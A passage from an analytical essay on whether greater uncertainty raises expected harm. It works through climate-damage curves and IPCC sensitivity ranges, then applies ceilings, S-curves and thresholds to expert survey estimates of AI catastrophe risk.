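where c is a constant that combines β with the discount factor. The forecast matters only through E[T²], which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. It is 10.88 for the 2007 forecast, 11.27 for the 2013 forecast with the same mean, and 11.00 for the one with the lower mean. So the planner would pay more after the 2013 report even if it lowered the average forecast from 3.12 °C to 3.08 °C. The increase is only about 1%, however, and it vanishes if the mean falls to 3.06 °C.

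Willingness to pay also reflects the planner's aversion to risk, so this result doesn't require the damage curve to be convex everywhere. But it depends on economic growth too, which can reverse the effect. In a 50-year simulation, Freeman and colleagues found that uncertainty about warming can reduce willingness to pay if the planner is very averse to risk and growth and warming are strongly correlated (above about 0.4). The hottest outcomes then tend to occur in futures where society is richest and losses count for less.

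Wagner and Zeckhauser read the IPCC's ranges differently, by fitting lognormal curves to them. They found that the change in 2013 raised the willingness to pay to keep warming below 2 °C from 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP. They also point out that lowering the bottom of the range could raise the mean, because it may stretch the tail above the range.

In 2021 the IPCC changed its range again, to 2.5–4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The next table applies the same method to all three reports, using a lognormal forecast with 17% probability below the likely range and 17% above it.

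| IPCC report | Likely range | Mean | Expected damage on Annan's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3.28 °C | 3.67% of GDP |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3.07 °C | 3.72% of GDP |
| 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3.26 °C | 3.21% of GDP |

On these fits, the mean and expected damage moved in opposite directions in both 2013 and 2021, so looking only at the mean would have been misleading. In 2013 the mean fell by 0.2 °C and expected damage rose slightly. In 2021 the mean rose by almost as much and expected damage fell by 14%. (A curve fitted to the IPCC's 2021 90% range of 2–5 °C gives expected damage of 3.32%, still well below the 2013 figure.)

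Lewandowsky and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that any reduction in uncertainty through further research will lower expected damage. The 2021 report fits this, but it could have given a range of 3.5–5 °C, which is just as narrow and would have raised expected damage to 5.3%. Before the research is done, the possible decreases and increases in expected damage average out, for the same reason that a study couldn't lower the expected loss of the planner with the 2-or-4 forecast.

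### Why should the mean stay fixed?

Geoff Chambers, another commenter under Annan's post, thought the whole exercise was based on a mistake. In Lewandowsky's graphs, the uncertainty about climate sensitivity grew while the mean stayed at exactly 3 °C, and Chambers asked what real situation could produce "such a mix of knowledge and doubt". He argued that nobody can be surer of an average than of the data behind it.

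But forecasters can hold the mean fixed without knowing the true value, because they calculate the mean from their own probabilities. Someone who gives even odds to 2 °C and 4 °C has a mean of 3 °C, even though they are certain that the answer is not 3 °C. Chambers also suspected that the result came from the skew of the distribution, which couldn't go below zero, so all the extra uncertainty extended it upward. Annan replied that the result doesn't depend on the skew, as his coin tosses show.

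A stronger version of the objection is that reasons for doubt usually support either a higher or a lower estimate, and if they support a lower one, greater uncertainty can go with lower expected damage. Suppose someone who was sure of 3 °C comes to think there is a one-in-three chance that the models exaggerate and the true figure is 1.5 °C. This person is less certain than before, but the mean has dropped to 2.5 °C, and expected damage on Annan's curve has fallen from 2.6% of GDP to 1.9%.

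A small drop in the mean can cancel the effect of a wider spread. If the standard deviation grows from 1 °C to 1.5 °C around a mean of 3 °C, expected damage on Annan's curve rises by an eighth, but it returns to its original level if the mean falls to 2.78 °C. The shifts between IPCC reports in the lognormal fits are about that size. Good evidence that the average forecast is a few tenths of a degree too high would therefore be a real answer to the uncertainty argument.

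This may have been Ben Pile's real argument. Another commenter, Tom Fiddaman, thought Pile was objecting that environmentalists had set the mean too high. In the passages Curry quoted, Pile lists earlier scares he considers exaggerated, including the Y2K computer bug, mad cow disease, flu pandemics, acid rain and the ozone hole.

The list is weak evidence about the climate. Governments cut the pollution that caused acid rain and ozone loss, and programmers repaired much code before 2000, so nobody saw how bad those problems would have been if left alone. Climate forecasts have erred in both directions. Svante Arrhenius's first estimate of climate sensitivity, in 1896, was 5–6 °C, which Wagner and Zeckhauser describe as too pessimistic. But Hunter found that sea level was rising about 60% faster than the central projection for 1990–2010, or about 45% faster after allowing for the 1991 eruption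 of Mount Pinatubo.

Pile also accused Lewandowsky of relying on the precautionary principle without saying so. Annan answered that Lewandowsky's argument was just the standard economic analysis of decisions under uncertainty. An expected-damage calculation gives full weight to the chance that warming turns out mild, whereas the precautionary principle covers only the possible harm.

The statistician William Briggs made two other criticisms in a blog post titled *Climate*. One is that Lewandowsky misrepresented David Murray, the chairman of Australia's Future Fund. Murray had said that people who aren't certain of a problem shouldn't take drastic action against it. Lewandowsky summarized this as "there is so much uncertainty that I am certain there isn't a problem". Briggs is right that Murray didn't say this. Murray's position was about the cost of acting, and the convexity argument alone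 can't refute it, because that argument doesn't compare the damage with the cost.

Briggs's other point is that harm is less certain than warming. In his example, there is a 90% chance that the climate changes, a 90% chance of harm if it does and a 10% chance of harm if it doesn't. The chance of harm is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so 90% is too high. The arithmetic is correct, but it corrects the average and has no bearing on how expected damage changes when the forecast spreads out around that average. Doubt about how much harm a given temperature would do also leaves expected damage unchanged, provided that the average harm at each temperature stays the same.

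Freeman and colleagues concede part of the fixed-mean objection. When they treat a wider range as bad news, they assume that the new information "adds to prior knowledge rather than merely correcting it". If scientists discover that an old study was biased upward, they should lower the mean, and the news may be good.

Wagner and Zeckhauser go further and suggest that even an unexpectedly low temperature reading may be bad news, because it reveals how poorly scientists understand the climate. But a surprising reading can widen the forecast only if the forecaster was already unsure how far to trust the model or the data. If errors are normally distributed and their size is known, every new reading narrows the forecast, however surprising it is.

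The best defence of holding the mean fixed is that uncertainty alone gives no reason to change it. A forecaster who expects future evidence to lower the estimate should lower it now, because that expectation is already information about the answer. After that adjustment, the remaining uncertainty could go either way, so it is right to compare cases with the same mean. A critic who concludes that expected damage is lower than modelled needs evidence about the climate showing that the errors run mostly in one direction.

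## Whether climate damages are in fact convex

Lewandowsky and colleagues took a convex damage curve from economic models because the models agree about the shape. That agreement is good evidence only if the modellers estimated the shape from data, but they often chose it themselves.

DICE, the model behind Annan's curve, is the most widely used of these models. The current version, DICE-2023, sets the loss as a percentage of world output at

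D = 0.3467 × T²

This comes to 3.1% at 3 °C of warming and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, built the 3.1% from three components. A synthesis of published damage studies supplies 1.6 percentage points, and a study of tipping points in the climate adds 1 point. The last 0.5 is their own judgement, an allowance for missing sectors, for effects that nobody has reliably measured and for uncertainty itself. (Anyone who uses this curve to work out the cost of uncertainty may therefore count a little of it twice.)

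Barrage and Nordhaus assumed that each component grows with the square of warming. Their equation allows a linear term, but they set it to zero. The evidence therefore determines only the coefficient, 0.3467, and any positive value makes the curve convex. A straight line through the same 3.1% loss at 3 °C would put the loss at 1.6% instead of 0.8% at 1.5 °C, and at 4.7% instead of 7.0% at 4.5 °C. They cite two earlier reviews in support of the quadratic, but DICE itself doesn't test it.

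A much gloomier curve has the same limitation. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, started from three statistical models that link each country's growth to its own weather. They added the average weather of the whole world, because a bad year everywhere may disrupt trade in ways that a local drought doesn't. The projected loss of world GDP in 2100 under high emissions, compared with low emissions, rose from about 11% to about 40%. They then summarized the projections with the curve

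loss = β × (warming)²

and put it into DICE-2023, where it lowered the economically optimal warming from about 2.7 °C to 1.7 °C. The projections could make β large or small, but they couldn't make the curve straight. Even if every degree had added exactly the same loss, the fitted curve would have bent upward. Their result is evidence about the size of the damage and not about its curvature.

One of the three models comes from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), which *Nature* has since retracted. According to Retraction Watch, all three authors agreed with the retraction. They said they had corrected their economic data and method, and they posted a revised version as a preprint. Neal and colleagues used different economic data but kept the form of the model, so their estimates from it are best set aside. Their main finding does not depend on that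 model, because adding global weather also raises the median loss in the other two, from 28% to 86% and from 4% to 19%.

### What the published estimates show

A better test is to fit curves of different shapes to the same estimates and compare how well they fit. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) does this with 69 estimates, from 39 studies, of how warming affects global income. In the table, each curve's weight shows how well it fits. The last two columns use the fitted curves to compare 3 °C of warming, known for certain, with the 2-or-4 forecast.

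| Curve | Loss at T °C | Weight | Loss at 3 °C | Added by the 2-or-4 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.45T + 0.082T² | 20.8% | 2.09 | 0.08 |
| Hyperbolic sine | sinh(0.41T) | 18.4% | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 0.17T² | 17.4% | 1.53 | 0.17 |
| Straight line | 0.79T | 13.9% | 2.37 | 0 |
| Line that steepens at 12.8 °C | 0.79T up to there | 13.2% | 2.37 | 0 |
| Quadratic with a sixth power | 0.19T² − 0.000011T⁶ | 11.8% | 1.70 | 0.18 |
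| Quadratic with a seventh power | 0.18T² − 0.00000099T⁷ | 11.6% | 1.62 | 0.17 |
| Exponential | 0.0078(eᵀ − 1) | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

*Losses in percent of income.*

The parabola fits best, and it is convex. But the straight line gets two-thirds of the parabola's weight, and Tol describes the weighted average of all the curves as "roughly linear". (His text counts seven curves where his table has eight, and the printed weights add up to 107%, so small differences between them mean little.)

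The parabola also has an advantage over the line because it has two adjustable numbers. When the second is zero it becomes a straight line, so it can never fit worse than the line. The Akaike criterion, a common correction, divides the weight by about 2.7 for each extra adjustable number, which would put the parabola well below the line. Among the curves with a single adjustable number, the hyperbolic sine and the quadratic beat the line by factors of only 1.3 and 1.2, which is hardly any evidence. The estimates clearly reject only the exponential, which bends the most sharply.

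It is hard to infer curvature from these estimates partly because many of them are for similar amounts of warming. Twenty-eight of the 69 are for warming between 2.5 °C and 3.2 °C, which helps to establish the level of damages in that range but not whether damages accelerate as warming increases. The studies also use very different methods, and their results at 1 °C of warming range from a gain of 2.3% to a loss of 3.8%, a spread that can easily obscure slight curvature.

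Comparing estimates within a single study avoids differences in method. In a simulation of the world economy by Kompas and colleagues, which Tol includes, the first four degrees of warming successively cost 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 1.0% of income. Another simulation, by Takakura and colleagues, has losses of 1.1% at 2 °C, 4.7% at 4 °C and 9.5% at 6 °C, so each additional two degrees adds more damage than the previous two. An expert survey by Howard and Sylvan is also convex, with losses of 2.2% at 1.2 °C, 8.5% at 3 °C, 16.1% at 5 °C and 25% at 7 °C. An exception is Nordhaus's 1994 survey of experts, with losses of 3.6% at 3 °C and 6.7% at 6 °C, so the second three degrees add slightly less damage than the first three. Most of these estimates are convex, but they come from simulations and expert opinion, not measurements.

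Some newer damage curves bend upward more sharply than a quadratic. Van der Wijst, Bosello, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, derived theirs from models of physical impacts. Their medium estimates are damages of about 2% of GDP in a scenario that stays well below 2 °C and 10–12% at 3 °C. A quadratic passing through 2% at 2 °C would reach only 4.5% at 3 °C.

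Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, give the highest of the recent summary estimates. For 3 °C of warming, excluding catastrophes, they estimate a loss of 3.2% of GDP if warming doesn't affect growth and 9.2% if it does. Including catastrophes, their best estimate is 7.1% to 12.6%, depending on how narrowly they define a catastrophe. They say their result differs from DICE-2023's mainly because of how studies were chosen and weighted and because they adjusted for differences in method. Tol thinks that in their 2017 analysis they misread some papers and counted some estimates twice.

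If the damage curve is convex, the loss at a single temperature affects how much uncertainty adds to expected damage, though it can't establish whether the curve is convex. The 2-or-4°C forecast adds 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to expected damage on a quadratic through Howard and Sterner's best estimates, compared with 0.35 on DICE-2023's curve.

### Damage to growth

Other economists estimate climate damages by comparing how fast a country's economy grows in warm years and cool ones. In many of these regressions, a warm year helps countries with an average temperature below about 13 or 14 °C and hurts hotter ones. The global total therefore depends on how much the gains in cooler countries offset the losses in hotter ones.

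*Distribution of climate damages in convergence-consistent growth projections* (Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reworks a well-known regression of this kind by Burke and colleagues. It first assumes, as Burke and colleagues did, that a warmer climate permanently changes a country's growth rate. Under high emissions, the effect on national incomes by 2100 ranges from a loss of 95% to a gain of 1,850%. Because losses cannot exceed 100% while gains have no limit, cold countries' gains grow faster than hot countries' losses from the mid-2080s, and the global loss starts to shrink. The curve of global damage against global temperature is therefore concave.

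Standard growth theory gives a reason to doubt such gains. A country that becomes more productive grows faster only until its stock of machines and buildings has caught up, then returns to its usual rate. Harding and colleagues added a term for this convergence and estimated that about 15% of the gap closes each year. Suppose a warmer climate adds one percentage point to a country's growth every year. Without convergence, the country is 2.2 times as rich after 80 years as it would otherwise have been, but with convergence the gain levels off at about 7%.

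Once Harding and colleagues allowed for convergence, the national effects in 2100 ranged from a loss of 23% to a gain of 30%, the global loss fell from 17% to 8.5%, and the damage curve became convex. This is some of the better evidence that climate damages are convex. The regression has both a linear and a squared temperature term, so the curve could have bent either way, and the squared term is about 2.4 times its standard error. When they allowed for both temporary and permanent effects, they found no significant permanent effect on growth. However, their global curve follows one high-emissions scenario through the century, so its hotter points are also its later ones, and its shape partly reflects the passage of time.

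Growth regressions are weak evidence for either shape. In a preprint of his article, Tol (2022) compared six studies that tie growth to the level of temperature, three of which implied small global gains from moderate warming. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) tested a range of damage functions by adding each one's predicted climate effects to the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, which ignore climate change, and comparing the results with actual growth in 2011–2019. The best functions reduced the average forecast error by only about 6%, and the most severe ones predicted contractions that didn't fit the record in several countries. But their data cover only about 1 °C of warming, so the test can't show how the damage curve bends at 3 °C.

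The disagreement about growth has large consequences for policy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, tested climate policies on 100 combinations of published model components. The costliest mistakes came from cutting emissions too slowly in models where warming does lasting damage to growth.

### Why the curve must flatten

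A society can't lose more than all of its output. If every further degree did at least as much harm as the one before, the loss would eventually pass 100%, as it does on DICE-2023's curve at 17 °C. A damage curve that respects this limit has to flatten somewhere, as does the one that Freeman and colleagues used to calculate willingness to pay:

D = 1 − e^(−βT²), with β = 0.006585

Here D is a fraction of output, equal to 5.8% at 3 °C. At low temperatures the curve is very close to the quadratic βT². Its second derivative is

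D″ = 2β(1 − 2βT²)e^(−βT²)

which is positive as long as 2βT² is less than 1. Convexity therefore ends at T = 1/√(2β), or about 8.7 °C, and beyond this inflection point each further degree does less harm than the last.

The loss at the inflection point is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39% of output, whatever the value of β. More severe damages therefore make the curve stop being convex at a lower temperature. With a β that matches DICE-2023 at low temperatures, the curve is convex up to 12 °C of warming. Neal and colleagues project a loss of about 40% of output in 2100 under high emissions. If 4 °C of warming caused a loss that large, a curve of this form would pass its inflection point just below 4 °C.

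### How risk aversion extends the result

Beyond the inflection point, more uncertainty can lower the expected loss of output. That uncertainty may still lower expected well-being, because losing a dollar hurts people more when they are poorer. Freeman and colleagues calculated how much flattening of the damage curve this effect can offset.

Let y be consumption without climate change, so that people are left with c = (1 − D)y. Let U(c) be the well-being they get from it, with

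U′(c) = c^(−γ)

U′ is the value of one more dollar. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly that value falls as people get richer. If γ is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and only average losses matter. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the consumption, and if γ is 2, it is worth four times as much.

Well-being as a function of warming is V(T) = U((1 − D(T))y). By Jensen's inequality turned upside down, every mean-preserving spread in T lowers expected well-being if V is concave. Differentiating twice gives

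V″ = y²D′²U″ − yD″U′

Next, substitute c^(−γ) for U′ and −γc^(−γ−1) for U″, and divide by the factors that are always positive. V″ is negative exactly when −γD′² − (1 − D)D″ is negative, or

D″ > −γD′²/(1 − D)

The right-hand side is never positive, so every strictly convex damage curve meets the condition. A concave curve also meets it if it bends gently enough, and it can bend more sharply when the planner is more risk-averse, damage is rising steeply, or little output is left.

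For the curve with β = 0.006585, the condition reduces to 2β(1 − γ)T² < 1. It holds up to 8.7 °C when γ is 0, as before, up to 12.3 °C when γ is 0.5, and at every temperature when γ is 1 or more.

Consider warming of 9 °C to 15 °C, which is far above any current forecast. On this curve, a certain 12 °C of warming destroys 61.3% of output. If warming is equally likely to be 9 °C or 15 °C, the loss is either 41.3% or 77.3%, an average of 59.3%, so uncertainty lowers the expected loss by two points. But a planner with γ = 1 considers that gamble as bad as a certain loss of 63.5%, and so worse than a certain 12 °C. Uncertainty still does harm here, even though the damage curve is concave, because the planner accounts for how poor people would be at 15 °C.

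Unless γ is 1, the condition requires that warming and economic growth be independent. It concerns well-being, so it doesn't support a claim about expected losses in GDP.

Tol's straight line meets the condition for any γ above zero, because its D″ is zero. But the losses are so small that risk aversion has little effect. With γ at 1, the 2-or-4 forecast is worse than a certain 3 °C by only 0.003% of income, about a hundredth of the 0.35% added by the curvature of DICE-2023's damage function. These figures treat the world as a single average consumer. The effect would be larger for poorer countries, because Tol finds that they are much more vulnerable to warming.

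### From 1.5 to 5 °C, and above

It is reasonable to assume that climate damages are convex between 1.5 and 5 °C of warming, though the case is weaker than the smooth curve in the DICE model makes it look. Most studies that estimate damage at several temperatures find that it accelerates as temperature rises. The clearest contrary result comes from regressions that let cold countries grow faster indefinitely, and it disappears when their economies converge. Still, the published estimates don't rule out damage that rises linearly with temperature.

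A planner who can't choose between a straight line and a convex curve can average them, and the average is still convex. The weighted average of all of Tol's curves gives a loss of 1.9% at 3 °C. Replacing a certain 3 °C with equal chances of 2 °C and 4 °C adds 0.10 percentage points to the expected loss, an increase of between 5% and 6%. The same forecast always adds a ninth on a pure quadratic, which is about twice the proportional increase. It adds a third if damages grow with the cube of warming, which would be closer to the estimates of van der Wijst and colleagues.

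Support for convexity is weaker at high temperatures. In the working-paper version of their article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put "a warning label" on their damage curve at these temperatures because they had calibrated it only for 1 to 4 °C. Modellers sometimes use the curve beyond that range. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) ran DICE-2023 with an AI boom on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which brings warming to 4.2 °C by 2100 if climate policy stays weak. They attribute the large climate losses partly to the convexity of the damage function, but 4.2 °C is above the range for which the function was calibrated.

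Only ten of Tol's 69 estimates are for warming above 5 °C, and they conflict. Howard and Sylvan's experts expect a loss of 25% at 7 °C, while a model in which people can move freely to cooler places gives 5% at 7.2 °C. The two curves with a sixth- or seventh-power term follow the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal for representing catastrophic damage at extreme temperatures. When the curves are fitted to Tol's estimates, however, that term has the opposite sign to the one Weitzman proposed, and both curves become concave at about 6 °C. At such temperatures, risk aversion is a firmer basis for the uncertainty argument than any estimated damage curve.

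## Losses with a ceiling or a threshold

Climate losses must flatten eventually because a society can't lose more than all of its output, but that happens at temperatures few people expect. The debate about AI centres on the greatest possible loss. If AI killed everyone, a more capable or more hostile AI couldn't add to the death toll. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, disastrously and for good. A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

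A rising damage function with a maximum can't be convex over an unlimited range. Call the maximum M, and suppose that harm rises from D(a) at some value a to D(b) at a higher value b. The average slope between them, k = (D(b) − D(a))/(b − a), is then positive. On a convex curve every later step adds at least as much harm as the earlier ones, so for any x beyond b

D(x) ≥ D(b) + k(x − b)

The right-hand side is a rising straight line that reaches M at x = b + (M − D(b))/k. If the curve stayed convex, harm would exceed its maximum beyond that point, so the curve must stop being convex somewhere. For example, if harm goes from 1% of the maximum at x = 0 to 3% at x = 1, a convex curve would have to reach 100% by x = 49.5.

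The curve may flatten much sooner than that, and the proof doesn't show where. The proof also applies only if the variable that harm depends on has no upper limit. The share of the world's computers that a hostile AI controls can't exceed 100%, so harm could rise at an increasing rate all the way to that maximum.

### Why bounded curves are often S-shaped

A ceiling forces a curve to be concave somewhere but doesn't force it to be convex anywhere. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, makes the case for a convex stretch by considering how the body responds to a dose. A zero dose produces no response, the first trace has practically no effect, a larger dose never produces a smaller response, and the response levels off at a maximum. The slope of such a curve therefore starts at zero, becomes positive and has to return towards zero, and the curve is convex where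 the slope rises and concave where it falls. Taleb offers this as a conjecture about smooth curves, but the slope argument proves that both stretches exist. He adds that harm becomes "flat" when something is totally broken.

This result depends mostly on the assumption about the first trace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, uses a curve that does not satisfy it. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which has probability 1 − e^(−H), where H is accumulated danger. This curve is steepest at zero and flattens toward a ceiling of 1, so it is concave throughout, and a mean-preserving spread in H lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged.

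Applied to AI capability, Taleb's assumption means that slightly improving a very weak system adds almost nothing to the chance of catastrophe. That seems reasonable, since doubling a pocket calculator's memory doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. But it is still an assumption about AI, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a worst case.

A standard S-shaped damage function is

D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

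The uncertain quantity x can take any value, and harm, D, runs from 0 to a maximum of 1. The second derivative of D is D(1 − D)(1 − 2D), which is positive when D is below 1/2 and negative when it is above. The inflection point is at x = 0. The table replaces a known value of x with equal chances of a value two units lower or two units higher.

| Average x | Harm if x is certain | The two possible harms | Expected harm |
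|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 or 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 or 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 or 0.98 | 0.74 |

At −2, a good outcome can reduce harm by at most 0.12, because harm can't fall below zero, while a bad outcome adds 0.38. At +2 the reverse is true, because harm is already near its ceiling and has much more room to fall than to rise.

So uncertainty should worry people who think catastrophe unlikely and reassure people who think it likely. Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee where AI will lead would, on this curve, comfort only someone who already expected the worst. (It wouldn't be much comfort, either. An expected harm of 0.74 is still dreadful.)

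The rule holds for symmetric spreads like these, but it can fail for lopsided ones. Suppose that instead of being −2 for certain, x has a 10% chance of being 20 and a 90% chance of being about −4.44. The average is still −2, but expected harm falls slightly, from 0.119 to 0.110. Because of the ceiling, an outcome of 20 does little more harm than an outcome of 5, but it raises the average much more, so the other outcomes have to be milder to keep the average at −2. If all outcomes stay below about 6.4, any spread with an average of −2 does raise expected harm, because the curve lies above its tangent at −2 up to that point.

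### A single threshold

Losing control of AI may be more abrupt than this curve, with no catastrophic harm below some threshold and the full loss above it. Expected harm is then the maximum loss times the chance of crossing. If the uncertain quantity has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is at c, then

chance of crossing = Φ((m − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity comes out less than z standard deviations above its mean.

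| Mean of the forecast | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the threshold | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units above the threshold | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

*Chance of crossing the threshold.*

Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes catastrophe seven times as likely for the forecaster in the top row and survival seven times as likely for the forecaster in the bottom row. Both forecasters' probabilities of catastrophe move towards 50%, but that figure comes from the symmetry of the normal distribution, not from ignorance alone.

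Taleb points out that when the threshold is far away, a change in the spread matters more than a change in the mean. For a normal forecast, the ratio of the spread's effect to the mean's effect is the distance from the mean to the threshold divided by σ. Raising the mean by 0.1 increases the chance of crossing from the table's 2.3% to 2.9%, while raising σ by 0.1 increases it to 3.5%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely therefore has more reason to check the forecast's spread than to fine-tune its mean.

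Nobody knows where the threshold is, either. If that uncertainty is also normally distributed and independent of the rest, the two variances add, so a standard deviation of 1 for the AI system and 1.73 for the threshold gives σ = 2. Measuring the system perfectly would still leave the threshold's standard deviation of 1.73. The chance of catastrophe, plotted against the measured value, would then be a smooth S-curve even though the harm itself jumps suddenly. Conversely, an S-curve approaches a step as it gets steeper, as Taleb and West (2022) note in *Working With Convex Responses*.

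### Does only the curve near the best estimate matter?

A distant ceiling matters little when uncertainty is small. If today's best estimate is on the convex part of the curve, a small uncertainty raises expected harm by about half the second derivative times the variance. On the S-curve at −2, that formula gives an increase of 0.16 for the two-unit spread, and the true increase is 0.14.

But uncertainty about AI isn't small. For even odds of six units either way, the formula gives an increase of 1.44, which is more than the greatest possible loss. The true increase is 0.37. For the lopsided forecast with the 10% chance of 20, the formula gives an increase of more than 2, but expected harm falls.

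The objection fails completely when the threshold is sharp. The damage curve is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its second derivative near the best estimate is zero. A planner who looked only at the curve near the best estimate would conclude that uncertainty made no difference, even though greater uncertainty had raised the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 15.9%.

Taleb and West use a better local test to compare uneven doses of a cancer drug with steady ones. They average the responses at x + λ and x − λ, then subtract the response at x. With λ = 2, this gives +0.14 at −2 on the S-curve and −0.14 at +2. The planner has to choose a λ as large as the real uncertainty, so that the test reflects any ceiling or threshold within that range.

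### Is extinction the ceiling?

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. For someone who counts those lives, killing the last 1% of humanity could be far worse than killing the 1% before them. Counting them raises the ceiling and changes the shape of the curve, but the curve still has to flatten.

To see the effect, keep the S-curve for harm to people alive now and add another one, four units further along and a thousand times as tall, for the loss of future generations:

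harm = D(x) + 1000 × D(x − 4)

At x = 2, the two-unit spread lowers expected harm from 0.88 to 0.74 if only the present generation counts. If future generations count too, the same spread raises expected harm from 120 to 260, because the inflection point moves from 0 to almost 4. Someone who thinks disaster is likely can therefore still have reason to fear uncertainty, if extinction is much worse than disaster and much less likely. At x = 6, where extinction is also likely, uncertainty lowers expected harm again.

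Outcomes worse than extinction, such as a future in which AI keeps vast numbers of people alive and suffering, would add another step higher up the curve. The proof still applies as long as there is a worst possible outcome. If there isn't one, the curve could be convex throughout, but it doesn't have to be. The square root of x, for example, has no maximum and is concave everywhere.

Losses without limit can also make the expected loss infinite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of losing 4 and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Jensen's inequality assumes finite averages, and more uncertainty can't raise an expected loss that is already infinite. Any ceiling on losses, however high, keeps the expected loss finite.

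Some ceilings come only from how harm is measured. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. In the version of the scale published by MIT FutureTech, level 5 covers both "1 million deaths" and an "existential threat to humanity". Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the first example. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the examples within a level may not be equivalent. A damage function based on the average severity scores would flatten at the top because of the questionnaire's scale.

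### Which side most experts are on

Most expert estimates of the worst outcomes are well below 50%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, but their answers probably reflected what people had written, including this survey.

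*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

But the same panel considers a smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the general public 35%.

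The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause an intermediate level of harm, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. If organisations and governments take no new precautions, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, with a high of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause harm on this scale would be at least 85%. But they overlap heavily, so it isn't clear whether the combined chance is above or below 50%.

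Some people think the worst outcome is more likely than not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the probability of "doom", including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 20% from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and under 0.01% from his colleague Yann LeCun. These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, though people who attend such events are not a random sample.

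The next table shows how some of these estimates would change if each came from a normal forecast with a single threshold and the forecaster then doubled the standard deviation. A stated probability already includes the uncertainty the forecaster recognises, so the last column applies to someone who decides that the original forecast was too confident but right on average.

| Estimate | Probability now | With twice the standard deviation |
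|---|---|---|
| LeCun, doom | 0.01% | 3% |
| Median expert, 10% of humanity killed by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 15% |
| Median AI researcher in 2023, extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 21% |
| Median expert, 10% of humanity killed by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 26% |
| Harvard audience, extinction or disempowerment | 50% | 50% |
| Median expert, 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | 62% | 56% |
| Yudkowsky, doom | 95% | 79% |

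*LeCun's figure is an upper limit and Yudkowsky's a lower one.*

In the table, the panel's experts put the chance of the small disaster above 50% and the chance of the huge one below it, so more uncertainty would make the small disaster less likely and the huge one more likely. With slow progress, they put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1%, or about 8 million expected deaths. A 62% chance of 50 deaths comes to 31 expected deaths. Doubling the standard deviation would remove about 3 expected deaths from the small disaster and add about 90 million to the huge one.

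## Uncertainty about the probability, yearly risk or date of an AI catastrophe

In the last table, greater uncertainty about a quantity, such as an AI system's distance from some threshold, changed forecasters' probabilities of catastrophe. In many debates about AI, people are uncertain about the probability itself. For example, one person says 1%, another says 19%, and a third respects both and doesn't know what to think.

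Suppose the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If its probability is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss is either 80 million or 1.52 billion, and the average is again 800 million. Expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, so it rises in a straight line as the probability rises. Widening the range of possible probabilities therefore doesn't change the expected loss if their average stays the same, however large the loss is.

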